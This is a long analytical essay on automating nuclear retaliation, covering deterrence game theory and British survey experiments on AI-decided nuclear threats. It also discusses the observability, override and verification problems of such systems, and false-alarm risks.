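Governments have sometimes tried to exploit this unpredictability. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". At the siege of Fort William Henry in 1757, the French commander Montcalm warned the British defenders that once his cannon fired he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. Some of the allies, who had fought for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column even though the British had surrendered as Montcalm asked.

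Pauly and McDermott make a good case that leaders might launch when a cost-benefit calculation says they shouldn't. How likely this is is harder to judge, because their evidence consists of historical episodes and general findings in psychology, and no leader has yet had to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. They note that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser describe a "brinkmanship myth", and that other studies find brinkmanship rare because leaders try to keep control in a crisis. They reply that scholars have looked for the evidence in the wrong place. They may be right, but this makes their theory hard to test, because anger that nearly led to a launch can leave much the same historical record as anger that never would have.

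Under the deterrence formula, a small chance of war may be enough to deter. Suppose a crisis has a 5% chance of producing a nuclear explosion, and the leader of the country hit has a 10% chance of responding with all-out war. The combined risk is 0.5%. This is well above the 0.1% threshold that applies if the loss from war is 10,000, but far too low to deter if the loss is 100. An automatic system replaces the leader's 10% chance of responding with near certainty, which raises the combined risk to almost 5%.

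### When the machine is itself the risk

No real automatic system would be perfectly reliable, so the difference between certain retaliation and a risk of war is smaller than it looks. A doomsday machine that works only one time in five means a 20% risk of war for the challenger, which makes Kahn's machine a form of Schelling's gamble. This arguably improves the machine, because with *C* at 100 a 20% risk still deters, and the defender has an 80% chance of surviving if the challenger attacks by mistake.

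False launches work differently. Let *q* be the chance that the system fires even though the challenger has held back. Restraint is then worth −*C* × *q* instead of 0, and the risk of war after an attack must satisfy

*p* > (10 + *C* × *q*) / (10 + *C*).

With *C* at 100 and *q* at 5%, the threshold rises from 9.1% to 13.6%, because only the added risk from attacking deters the challenger. The risk from an error-prone system therefore helps deter an attack only if the challenger can reduce it by backing off.

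A state could create this risk by switching the system on during a crisis and promising to switch it off once the adversary gives way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of an accident could make the target back down. If the system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing by mistake each day, the challenger in the example would not think the prize worth a stand-off it expected to last more than about 95 days. The defender, which shares the danger, would have a limit of about 105 days. Neither government could estimate the error rate well enough to know which of them could tolerate the longer stand-off. This is ordinary brinkmanship with a computer as the source of the risk, and it requires an off switch, which the argument for certain retaliation rules out.

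*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) formally models a challenger who decides whether to try to take something and a defender who then decides whether to fight or give way. Neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose, but any conventional war has some chance of turning nuclear for as long as it lasts. Schram lists reliance on potentially faulty automated launch systems among the things that raise this chance.

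To deter, the defender needs an army strong enough to meet two conditions: the challenger must expect to lose by fighting, and the defender must itself be willing to fight. Nuclear risk helps with the challenger and hurts with the defender. If both sides have the same stakes, Schram's formulas reduce to a simple pair. Let *V* be the value of the prize, adjusted for how quickly the armies tend to reach a decision, and *K* the cost of each day of war, including the nuclear risk. The defender's chance of winning the conventional war must be at least *V*/*K* to put off the challenger, and at least 1 − *V*/*K* to make fighting worthwhile for the defender. With *V* at 6, the stricter of these requires:

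- a 60% chance of winning when *K* is 10
- a 50% chance when added nuclear risk raises *K* to 12
- a 70% chance when *K* reaches 20

A little instability lets the defender manage with a weaker army, but a lot of it means the defender needs a stronger army than it would with none. The challenger can then count on fear of the launch system to make the defender reluctant to fight. The credibility problem therefore returns one step earlier, when the defender decides whether to enter a conventional war at all. A machine triggered directly by the invasion would avoid this problem.

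The model also implies that slowly accumulating risk gives both sides a reason to finish quickly, since a short war leaves less time for mistakes. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully. The case fits the theory, though Moscow may have had other reasons for haste. If Schram is right, an unreliable system running in the background could encourage the sudden seizure it was meant to prevent.

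Opaque software creates a different difficulty. McDermott (2026) warns that artificial intelligence in weapons increases the danger of misperception and miscalculation and adds to time pressure. Brinkmanship as Schelling and Powell describe it requires each side to have some idea of the odds. Pauly and McDermott cite Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert's criticism that Schelling confused risk, to which people can assign probabilities, with uncertainty, which nobody can measure. A learned system creates uncertainty in this sense if even its designers cannot state what would trigger it. Its owner might intend to run a 1% risk and actually run a 30% one. This might frighten the adversary more, since people tend to give extra weight to dangers that seem uncontrollable, but the adversary might equally dismiss the threat.

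### Alerts, public threats and madmen

Hair-trigger alert, which keeps weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning, comes closest to an unreliable automatic system. It raises the chance of a mistaken launch, but a person still gives the order. It is useful for brinkmanship because a leader can order the forces to stand down when the adversary concedes. It also creates unplanned dangers. In October 1969 President Nixon sent eighteen nuclear-armed B-52 bombers towards Soviet airspace to pressure Moscow and North Vietnam. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two bombers flew so close together that a classified report later called the operation unsafe.

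A public threat relies on the leader's reputation instead of on accidents. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reproduces Schelling's discussion of Kennedy's address of 22 October 1962, which declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would require "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Kennedy was claiming that his response would be automatic, less than six months after his defence secretary had explained a strategy of controlled and flexible response. Nobody fired a missile from Cuba, so the threat was never tested. Schelling thought that a government that has to appear responsible "can hardly cultivate forever the appearance of impetuosity". A government that hands retaliation to a machine still has a reputation for responsibility to protect, although the machine itself has none.

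Nixon's bomber flights were part of what he called the "madman theory". He wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. It didn't work. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later explained that Hanoi saw Nixon's "big stick" getting smaller as American troops left step by step. Pauly and McDermott conclude that the act persuaded Hanoi that Nixon was fully in control and trying to manipulate it.

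A leader who convinced his adversaries that he was mad would still have failed, because he could not have assured them that they would be safe if they complied. Adversaries facing a machine with a fixed and visible rule can have that assurance, unless the machine also fires by mistake or nobody can state its rule.

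## Do people find automated threats more believable?

No government is known to have threatened another with a nuclear launch that a machine would decide, so there are no historical cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain, two on the public and one on MPs, and published the results in January 2026. The public found an automated threat more believable than one under human control. MPs did not find it more believable, but somewhat more of them were ready to give in to it than to the threat under human control.

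### The Estonia scenario

Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. The war in Ukraine has formally ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and the NATO treaty commits Britain to help defend Estonia. Everyone began with a vague threat, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier draft of the study. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia, and adds only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack.

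Respondents then read a version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses this line. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because a threat of all-out nuclear attack might have been unbelievable however Russia made it. In the first study, chance decided which of two forms of the threat each person saw:

- **Human-controlled.** Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military.
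- **Automated.** Putin also announces that artificial intelligence will launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision, and the intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, as a measure of credibility. To measure effectiveness, they were asked how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining other NATO forces in crossing it. The public also answered questions about accidents, the threat from Russia, military spending and nuclear disarmament.

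### What the public thought

Study 1 surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023 through Prolific, an online survey platform. Respondents' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat than for the human-controlled one. Strong opposition to crossing the line was also higher, at 20% against 10.9%, but that is only one end of the scale. Overall support for crossing the line differed much less, staying between 42% and 47%. Perceived credibility accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to back down, so other factors probably contributed too.

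Study 2 repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might well include an override. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible. Its effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

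In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the effect on credibility at "over 13 percentage points" in a survey of more than 1,000 citizens. The sample size suggests that this figure comes from Study 2. The 12.3 points in Study 1 is a difference between average estimates, so it does not mean that 12 more people in every hundred expected a launch.

Making the nuclear threat explicit also had a large effect. In Study 1, 35% of respondents thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons after the vague threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one, automated or not. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. A leader can therefore get much of this effect on the British public without automating the threat.

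Schwartz and Horowitz did not find the backlash they expected automation to provoke. The automated and human-controlled threats did not differ significantly in how threatened the British felt, or in their support for military spending and nuclear disarmament. Compared with the vague threat, both raised alarm and support for spending, and lowered support for disarmament. Because any explicit nuclear threat left alarm high and support for disarmament low, automation had little room to add to the reaction. The null results are therefore weak evidence that automation has no drawback for the coercer.

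### Fear of accidents

In Study 1, automation added more than 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would launch by mistake while NATO stayed behind the line. This is a problem for the theory because a threat deters only through the risk that crossing the line adds, as the formula for false launches showed. If the prize is worth 10 and war is a loss of 100, a 13-point rise in the risk of an accident raises the chance of retaliation needed for deterrence by about 12 points. Automation raised the perceived chance of retaliation by 12.3 points, so the two effects almost cancel.

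Given those beliefs, the automated threat should have deterred hardly any better than the human-controlled one, but respondents still became more opposed to crossing the line. Perhaps few of them weighed one risk against the other. Fear of an accident is a reason to back down only if Russia would then switch the system off, and an invader that intends to keep Estonia has an obvious reason to leave it on.

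### What the MPs thought

For Study 3, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 MPs in October 2024. Labour members made up 67% of the sample, against 61% of all MPs, and the Conservative share almost matched the real one. The wording was the milder version from Study 2. Because the sample was small, each MP saw both nuclear threats, in random order, so that Schwartz and Horowitz could compare each person's answers. Their 2025 draft gives the averages:

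| | Vague threat | Human-controlled nuclear threat | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat (seven-point scale, higher means readier to back down) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch if NATO does not cross the line | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought the two nuclear threats were about equally likely to be carried out, and the small difference in accident risk was not statistically significant. But when Schwartz and Horowitz grouped the answers into support for crossing the line and all other responses, support was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat. In a sample of 117, that is a net change of ten or eleven people. On the full scale, automation added 0.18 points to the threat's effectiveness, while replacing a vague threat with a human-controlled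 nuclear one added 0.39. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, the average MP leaned towards crossing the line whichever threat Putin made.

The MPs' estimates help explain why. They put the chance of an accidental launch so high that crossing the line added only about 12 percentage points of risk under the human-controlled threat and about 11 under the automated one. An MP who held these average beliefs and weighed the odds would have had no more reason to respect the automated threat than the human-controlled one. Probably few MPs reasoned this way, however. Most favoured intervening, which would be surprising if they believed there was a one-in-four chance of an accidental nuclear strike, and some may have used the percentages to express worry rather than to estimate the odds.

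Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may be less worried than the public about accidents because they expect a country to test such a system before deploying it. Experts seem to share more of the public's worry than MPs do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

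### Why give in to a threat that is no more credible?

Uncertainty is one of two explanations Schwartz and Horowitz offer for the MPs' split result. An MP might put the chance of nuclear use at 39% in both cases but feel less sure of the figure for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Similarly, the loss from a nuclear war might be infinite, while the loss from backing down over Estonia is finite.

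The comparison does not quite work, because Pascal's argument depends on how bad the worst outcome is, and both versions of the threat had the same worst outcome. Being unsure of a probability also does not change the expected loss from a single decision. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 68% should expect the same loss as someone who is certain it is 39%. The explanation therefore holds only if MPs dislike unknown odds regardless of the expected loss. Many people do, but the MPs answered questions about credibility, effectiveness and accidents, and none about how confident they were in their estimates.

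The other explanation is that an MP may think it easier to justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated launch system than to a familiar kind of threat from Putin. Automation then gives the target an excuse, and its effect has little to do with making it harder for Putin to back down. A coercer would still benefit, but a frightening new weapon of another kind might work just as well.

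Chance may also have played a part, since the study was small and the difference on the full scale only just reached statistical significance. Credibility did not rise significantly among the MPs, and effectiveness did not rise significantly in Study 2. Both effects were clear only in Study 1, where participants were told most bluntly that a computer would decide. The milder wording cannot fully explain the MPs' result on credibility, because the public in Study 2 read the same wording and did find the automated threat more believable.

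### From a survey to a crisis

In the survey, respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to confirm this for itself, and might not be able to. The experiments therefore measure how automation affects people who have good reason to believe the system is on. If respondents had thought it equally likely to be on or off, and the effect had shrunk in proportion, the 12-point effect in Study 1 would have been six points.

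In the August article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that, given their results, a "reasonable non-zero probability" that the system is real might be enough to make a target consider backing down. This is plausible, but none of the experiments varied how likely the system was to exist. In the same article, they acknowledge that the effects are "meaningful but modest" and that many respondents did not change their views.

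Even with confirmation from the intelligence agencies, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39%. If they had believed that the machine worked and could not be overridden, they should have answered close to 100%. Some may have assumed that Putin could still cancel the launch, which the wording allowed, or that the system would fail. Others may have disbelieved the scenario. In any of these cases, they were not judging the irrevocable commitment that the theory describes, and a more convincing version might have had a larger effect.

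The two threats also differed in more than who makes the decision. The automated one included a second public announcement by Putin, which puts more of his reputation at stake, and it described the trigger differently. Under the general threat, Russia would respond if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its forces in Estonia. Under the automated threat, the computer would respond to a missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, and the description did not mention where they were going. Respondents may have expected the machine to fire sooner as well as more reliably, which could account for part of the rise in both perceived credibility and perceived accident risk.

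MPs know more about politics than the average citizen, but most are not nuclear experts. In a real crisis, the prime minister and a few colleagues would decide, with secret briefings and military advice. Schwartz and Horowitz defend their samples with a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared 162 experimental effects in elites and the public and found that more than 98% were in the same direction for both groups. Other researchers, though, have found relatively large gaps between elites and the public in basic support for using nuclear weapons.

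Public opinion can still influence leaders who decide without consulting it. In experiments on members of Israel's parliament, politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Sukin and Seitz (2026) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* that public attitudes affect nuclear credibility, especially in democracies. If so, an automated threat could influence a government by frightening its voters. The studies of the public give only mixed support for this, since the effect on willingness to back down was not significant in the second one.

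Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and small changes in presentation can shift opinions about nuclear war. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychological biases increased support for nuclear strikes. These included reliance on gut feeling, numbness to large numbers of deaths, and the effect of judging options by comparison. The experiments concerned the use of nuclear weapons, not submission to a threat, but comparison may also have affected the MPs' answers, because each MP saw both the automated and the human-controlled threat. However, Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological studies that found such designs give much the same answers as showing each person a single version.

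The scenario is plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz cite press reports that American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. But governments may talk differently from politicians answering a survey. In November 2024, weeks after the MPs answered, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric was "not going to deter our support for Ukraine".

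The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and respondents' ideas of what a computer can do may have changed a good deal since. No other team appears to have repeated the experiments. A new version could vary how sure the intelligence agencies are that the system is on and tell respondents explicitly whether Putin can switch it off.

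## How can an adversary know that the machine exists and cannot be stopped?

Unlike the survey respondents, a real adversary has to find out for itself whether a machine exists, is running and would respond to the act in question (observability). It also has to find out whether the machine's owner could still call off the response (irrevocability). A successful test launch would show that the system works, but somebody in the capital might still be able to switch it off.

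### Why software makes a poor signal

An enemy can see a burned bridge from the other bank and count missile silos by satellite. But whether a missile launches on a computer's order or waits for an officer's approval may depend only on code, and the silo, cables and antennas can be the same either way. Programmers can also change the code overnight, so an adversary who confirmed that the system was fully automatic could not be sure that it still was the next day.

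Michael Horowitz raised this difficulty in *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article on autonomous weapons. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk, he concentrates on two features: greater speed and less human control over battlefield choices. The second would tie a government's hands, but a government can hardly demonstrate it before a conflict begins, and an adversary may doubt that anyone has switched the system on. Horowitz has compared a state in this position to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window.

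Publishing the code would help, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to do so, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Some weaknesses could let the enemy disable the system. They also suggest that governments announce sanctions in advance against any state they catch building an automatic launch system. A state that proved its commitment would then be giving those governments evidence for sanctions against it.

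Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether such a machine existed and could be stopped. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts of Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret, still differ on how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

### How noise can destroy a commitment

A fairly reliable intelligence service may not be good enough. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

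In the deterrence game, even a small chance of spying errors can remove the machine's deterrent effect. Suppose that the machine costs the defender 1 to build and run, and that the challenger's spies report correctly 99% of the time whether it exists. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, neither side randomises and neither can do better by changing only its own plan. If the defender is certain to build the machine, the challenger will treat any report of "no machine" as a mistake and hold back. But then the defender can save the 1 by not building, and the challenger will still hold back, so "always build" is not an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the defender builds nothing and the challenger attacks regardless of what the spies report, just as if the machine were invisible.

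Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomisation. His game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise, with an outcome close to that of full commitment when the noise is small. In the deterrence game, the defender usually builds the machine but sometimes doesn't, so the challenger can learn something from a report of "no machine". The challenger holds back when its spies report a machine and occasionally attacks when they report none.

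| Error rate of the spies | How often the defender builds | How often the challenger attacks after a report of "no machine" | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 91% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 66% | 22% | 2.1 |
| 8% | 53% | 83% | 7.7 |

The defender would lose 10 with no machine, but with perfect observation it would lose only the 1 it spends on the machine. Commitment therefore keeps most of its value at an error rate of 1% and little of it at 8%. Above about 8.2% this equilibrium disappears, because the challenger would too often attack a real machine by mistake. Governments do not choose their deterrents at random, but the percentages can represent what each side cannot predict about the other. Spies trying to learn if a program waits for human approval could easily be wrong more than one time in twelve.

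*Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* (Bhaskar, 2005) describes a more general reply by Werner Güth and colleagues, which covers finite games with any number of leaders and followers. These replies show that commitment is still possible, but the equilibrium in which there is no machine and an attack is certain also still exists, and the two governments could end up there.

Observation may also cost money. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games even a small cost of looking gives both sides the same payoffs as if the leader's move were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, so the leader has no reason to pay to commit. Randomising can avoid this problem in the deterrence game too. If spying costs the challenger 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the defender builds 99% of the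 time and the challenger looks 10% of the time, attacking only when it looks and finds nothing.

In a 1991 article, the economist Michael Katz examined completely secret contracts with agents. A firm might hire a negotiator on terms that reward stubbornness, but a rival who can't see the contract has no particular reason to expect those terms. A secret contract can still work as a commitment if employing an agent changes behaviour for a reason the rival already understands, such as the agent's greater aversion to risk. An adversary might similarly know that officers are bolder than presidents without seeing the officers' orders. It can't draw the same kind of conclusion about a computer, because the computer's behaviour depends on code the adversary hasn't seen.

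### The off switch

The builder of an automatic retaliation system has good reasons to want an override. The sensors may give a false alarm, the code may have a bug, or the adversary may back down at the last minute. But after a real attack, using the override would cut the defender's loss from 100 to 10. A challenger who knows about the override can therefore expect the defender to use it, which brings back the original credibility problem.

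A defender with a hidden override can deter a challenger who believes the machine cannot be stopped, and still stop it if deterrence fails. The threat is then a bluff, even though the machine is real. Because almost every builder would want such an override, a challenger has reason to suspect one even in a system that has none.

Restricting the override to false alarms would not help, because someone must decide whether an alarm is false, and after a real attack that person has a strong reason to call it false. Giving the adversary a second key, so that neither side could cancel alone, would not help either. After an attack, both sides would rather cancel than lose 100, so both would turn their keys.

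A short override window might work better. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that in one of the 2003 Patriot accidents, the operators had one minute to override the system but let it fire. A window that people seldom use leaves the commitment largely intact, but it also stops few false alarms. The adversary would also have to know how short the window was.

Another possibility is to keep the override but make it expensive to use. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a different commitment problem: how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative proposals is for Washington to put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. To work in the deterrence game, the forfeit would have to exceed 90, nine times what the defender loses by giving way. It is hard to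 imagine a government putting that much in escrow.

Patell and Guest also point out that leaders and their aims change, so a commitment that seems credible under one government may not survive the next. This matters less for a machine switched on for a single crisis, because the commitment only has to last until the crisis ends. For a permanent system, the adversary must consider every future leader who could order engineers to dismantle it.

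### Bluffing and substitutes for proof

If claiming to have a machine can deter an attack, a state may be tempted to bluff. When the challenger can't tell whether the machine exists, bluffing is better for the defender than building one, because both deter equally well, but if deterrence fails the bluffer loses 10 and the builder loses 100. A state that cares only about credibility would therefore never build a machine that nobody can verify, and a challenger who works this out will dismiss the claim.

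A state's claim to have built such a machine is more believable if the state has another reason to build it, such as fear of decapitation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that autocratic regimes known to distrust their own militaries might also find it easier to persuade others. In both cases, the state would want the system even if it didn't need to convince an adversary.

Bluffing can lead to war. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who suffers a penalty for backing down from a public threat. If the penalty is too small, defenders who would not fight make the same threats as those who would. Challengers sometimes test these threats, and some of them meet a defender who fights. In one numerical example, a defender known to be resolved deters two challengers in five, and the penalty must be at least two-thirds of the value of the prize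 to stop unresolved defenders from bluffing. In another, a defender known to be resolved deters two challengers in three, which makes bluffing more tempting. The penalty must then exceed the value of the prize, and at that point even an unresolved defender would rather fight than back down.

Their alternative is to automate the signal and let people decide whether to fight. Before the state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a law or an algorithm that ties a visible expense, such as using up ammunition, to its resolve. The expense can be tiny because its meaning comes from the rule. If the state is more likely than not to be resolved, the least expensive rule has the resolved state do nothing and the unresolved one incur the expense.

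This is much less dangerous than automatic retaliation, but it depends on the same two conditions. Sawada and colleagues assume that the challenger sees the rule and that the defender can't depart from it. A government that turned out to lack resolve would have a strong reason to interfere with a system about to reveal this. It is also unclear how an algorithm would measure a government's resolve.

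Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that could make a claim of automation more believable without proving it:

- **Demonstrations.** A test can show that the sensors, software and launchers work together. It can't show that the system will be on in a crisis, or that nobody secretly pressed a button during the test.
- **Public statements.** A leader who announces that the system is active puts his reputation at stake. But a bluff comes to light only when an attack brings no retaliation, and voters may then be more relieved than angry.
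- **Private messages.** Earlier research suggests that these can add credibility too. A private message spares the target some public embarrassment if it gives way, though fewer people learn of the lie if it was a bluff.
- **Foreign intelligence.** Intercepted messages and human sources are probably the best evidence, because the defender did not mean to provide them. A determined bluffer could plant both.
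- **Reputation.** A state that a rival has caught lying will find its next claim harder to sell, while honesty now may help later. But an automatic system that deters successfully never fires, so it does little to build a record of honesty.

A government can also stay deliberately vague, as Washington does about whether it would defend Taiwan. Schwartz and Horowitz think this could create some fear of automation with less damage to the state's reputation and less risk of escalation than an announcement. Vagueness would also make it easier for the defender to back down, which weakens the commitment.

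### How much belief is enough?

If the challenger would lose 100 in a war, the deterrence threshold is a 9.1% chance of retaliation. Suppose the challenger thinks there is a 60% chance that the machine exists, a 50% chance that it is on if it exists, and a 40% chance that nobody would cancel the response. The combined probability is 12%, which deters an attack. If the last figure falls to 30%, the combined probability is 9%, and the challenger attacks. If the challenger would lose 1,000, the threshold is about 1%, so either combined probability would be more than enough.

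This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's view that a doubtful claim can still work, especially when the war would be terrible. But a state that has really given up control needs the challenger's estimate to exceed the threshold by a wider margin than a state that has only pretended to, because it loses far more if the estimate falls just below it.

### Could technology supply the proof?

Most work on verifying military AI concerns bans, which a state may want to evade. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz as saying that arms control for autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says hardware is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, at least in principle, but that it is unclear what hardware-based verification would look like in this field. A state that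 wants its threat believed has an advantage because it can invite inspectors in.

| Remedy | How it works | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Foreign experts examine the sensors, launchers and perhaps the code | A system exists and could launch | Whether the code changes after they leave, and whether there are controls they did not see |
| Attested code | A secure chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program it loads and signs it, so that outsiders can check it | That chip loaded exactly that program | Whether the chip controls any missiles, and whether its sensor data are real |
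| Tamper-evident hardware | Seals or special casings record attempts to open the equipment | Nobody has opened it since the last check | Whether the owner would break the seal after an attack, or bypass the box altogether |

Together, these methods could make much of the system observable to an adversary. Inspectors could trace the cables from the sensors to the launchers and seal the equipment, and a chip could report throughout a crisis that the agreed program was running. But the adversary would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and interpret any broken data link, which could result from an accident, sabotage or the defender changing its mind.

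Irrevocability is harder to prove because it requires showing that something does not exist. An inspector can confirm that a launch computer exists, but would have to search the whole command system to rule out another way of stopping it. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with commitments to restraint, which require rivals to believe that no undisclosed AI system exists anywhere in the country. They add that anyone with access to a trained model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so outsiders would need evidence that nobody had altered the model since the last check. Hardware that could enforce limits on AI systems might take several more years to develop.

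Ordinary security hardware is also unsuitable for this purpose because it typically erases its keys and stops working when someone tampers with it, which would let a leader cancel the retaliation. To prevent this, the designers would have to make tampering, or even a power cut, trigger the launch, so an electrician's mistake could start a nuclear war.

### When each side can read the other's code

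The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described the ideal case in 2004 with the concept of program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program to play a game for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. He used the idea to show how players who meet only once can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each would otherwise do better by betraying the other.

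The same idea works in the land dispute, where war is worth 0, giving way 1, negotiation 3 and an unopposed seizure 4. Suppose both countries submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, negotiate. Otherwise, seize the land.*

The two programs match, so both countries negotiate and get 3. If one country submits a different program, its rival seizes the land, and the best that country can do is give way and get 1. Neither country can gain by changing its program, so the threat to seize the land keeps both to the agreement without either carrying it out.

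More generally, Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. But the model assumes that each side reads the code that will actually run, and that nobody can later change it or shut it down. Real states struggle to meet these conditions of observability and irrevocability.

Comparing programs word for word is also fragile. If one country's programmers add a harmless comment or rename a variable, the programs no longer match and both countries seize the land. A more flexible program would have to determine what the other one does, and computer scientists have proved that no method can do this for every program. A defender could write a rule short enough for anyone to understand, but an adversary would then also know which acts it does not cover.

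## Can a machine always retaliate when it should and never when it should not?

Even a machine that an adversary can see and nobody can stop has to distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. Nuclear weapons should always work when a country's leaders order their use, and never go off otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma.

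To make sure it can always retaliate, the United States spends heavily on communications meant to survive an attack and trains its crews to carry out orders under any conditions. To prevent accidental or unauthorized use, sensors in each warhead block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin and altitude changes of a real flight. Crews must also authenticate orders, and some weapons have carried electronic locks. Measures that help with one aim can hurt the other. Giving local commanders authority to fire makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but also makes it more likely that someone confused in battle will fire without good reason.

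Automation makes a state more likely to retaliate when it should, because a computer does not refuse or hesitate and need not die with the leadership. But the ability to refuse or delay also gives people their last chance to notice a mistake, and a state cannot rule out refusal after a real attack without losing that chance. Feaver says engineers have been able for decades to build a launch system that needs no people, and that every generation of strategic leaders has understood that building one would be "foolhardy in the extreme".

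### What should the machine wait for?

How often a machine launches by mistake depends heavily on its trigger condition.

| Rule | When the response starts | The error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensors report missiles in flight, before any have landed | A false alarm starts a nuclear war |
| Launch after confirmed detonations | Sensors confirm nuclear explosions on the state's own territory | The state answers an accident or a third party's bomb as if its main adversary had attacked |
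| Retaliation after riding out the attack | The attack is over and the surviving forces respond | Nothing happens, because the attack destroyed the weapons, the leaders or the links between them |

Launch on warning leaves very little time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take much less. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) explains that American planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch itself, which leaves at most about 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president and making the decision. The United States adopted this posture in 1979 because it feared that a surprise attack would destroy its land-based missiles in their silos. The posture is officially called "launch under attack", although it allows the president to launch before anything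 has landed. The Russian term usually translated the same way means launching after the first explosions but before the attack ends.

A state has a reason to choose launch on warning if it automates for speed or because its missiles are vulnerable, but not if it automates only for credibility, because certain retaliation a day later should deter about as well as certain retaliation in ten minutes. A state that wants only credibility can use one of the slower rules, as long as the computer and enough weapons would survive. Five nuclear explosions would trigger Kahn's doomsday machine, and the reported conditions for activating Perimeter also include nuclear explosions.

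A machine meant to deter conventional attacks can't use this safeguard. In the Estonia scenario from the British surveys, Putin's computer would respond to a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Aircraft move all the time, so such a system would have far more chances to be wrong than one that waits for a nuclear explosion.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American missile warning relies on satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and on radars that track objects in flight. The satellites have to be sensitive, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a launch. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which duty officers assessed a possible threat to North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Four alarms in that period went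 on to a second level, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the third, which brings in the president.

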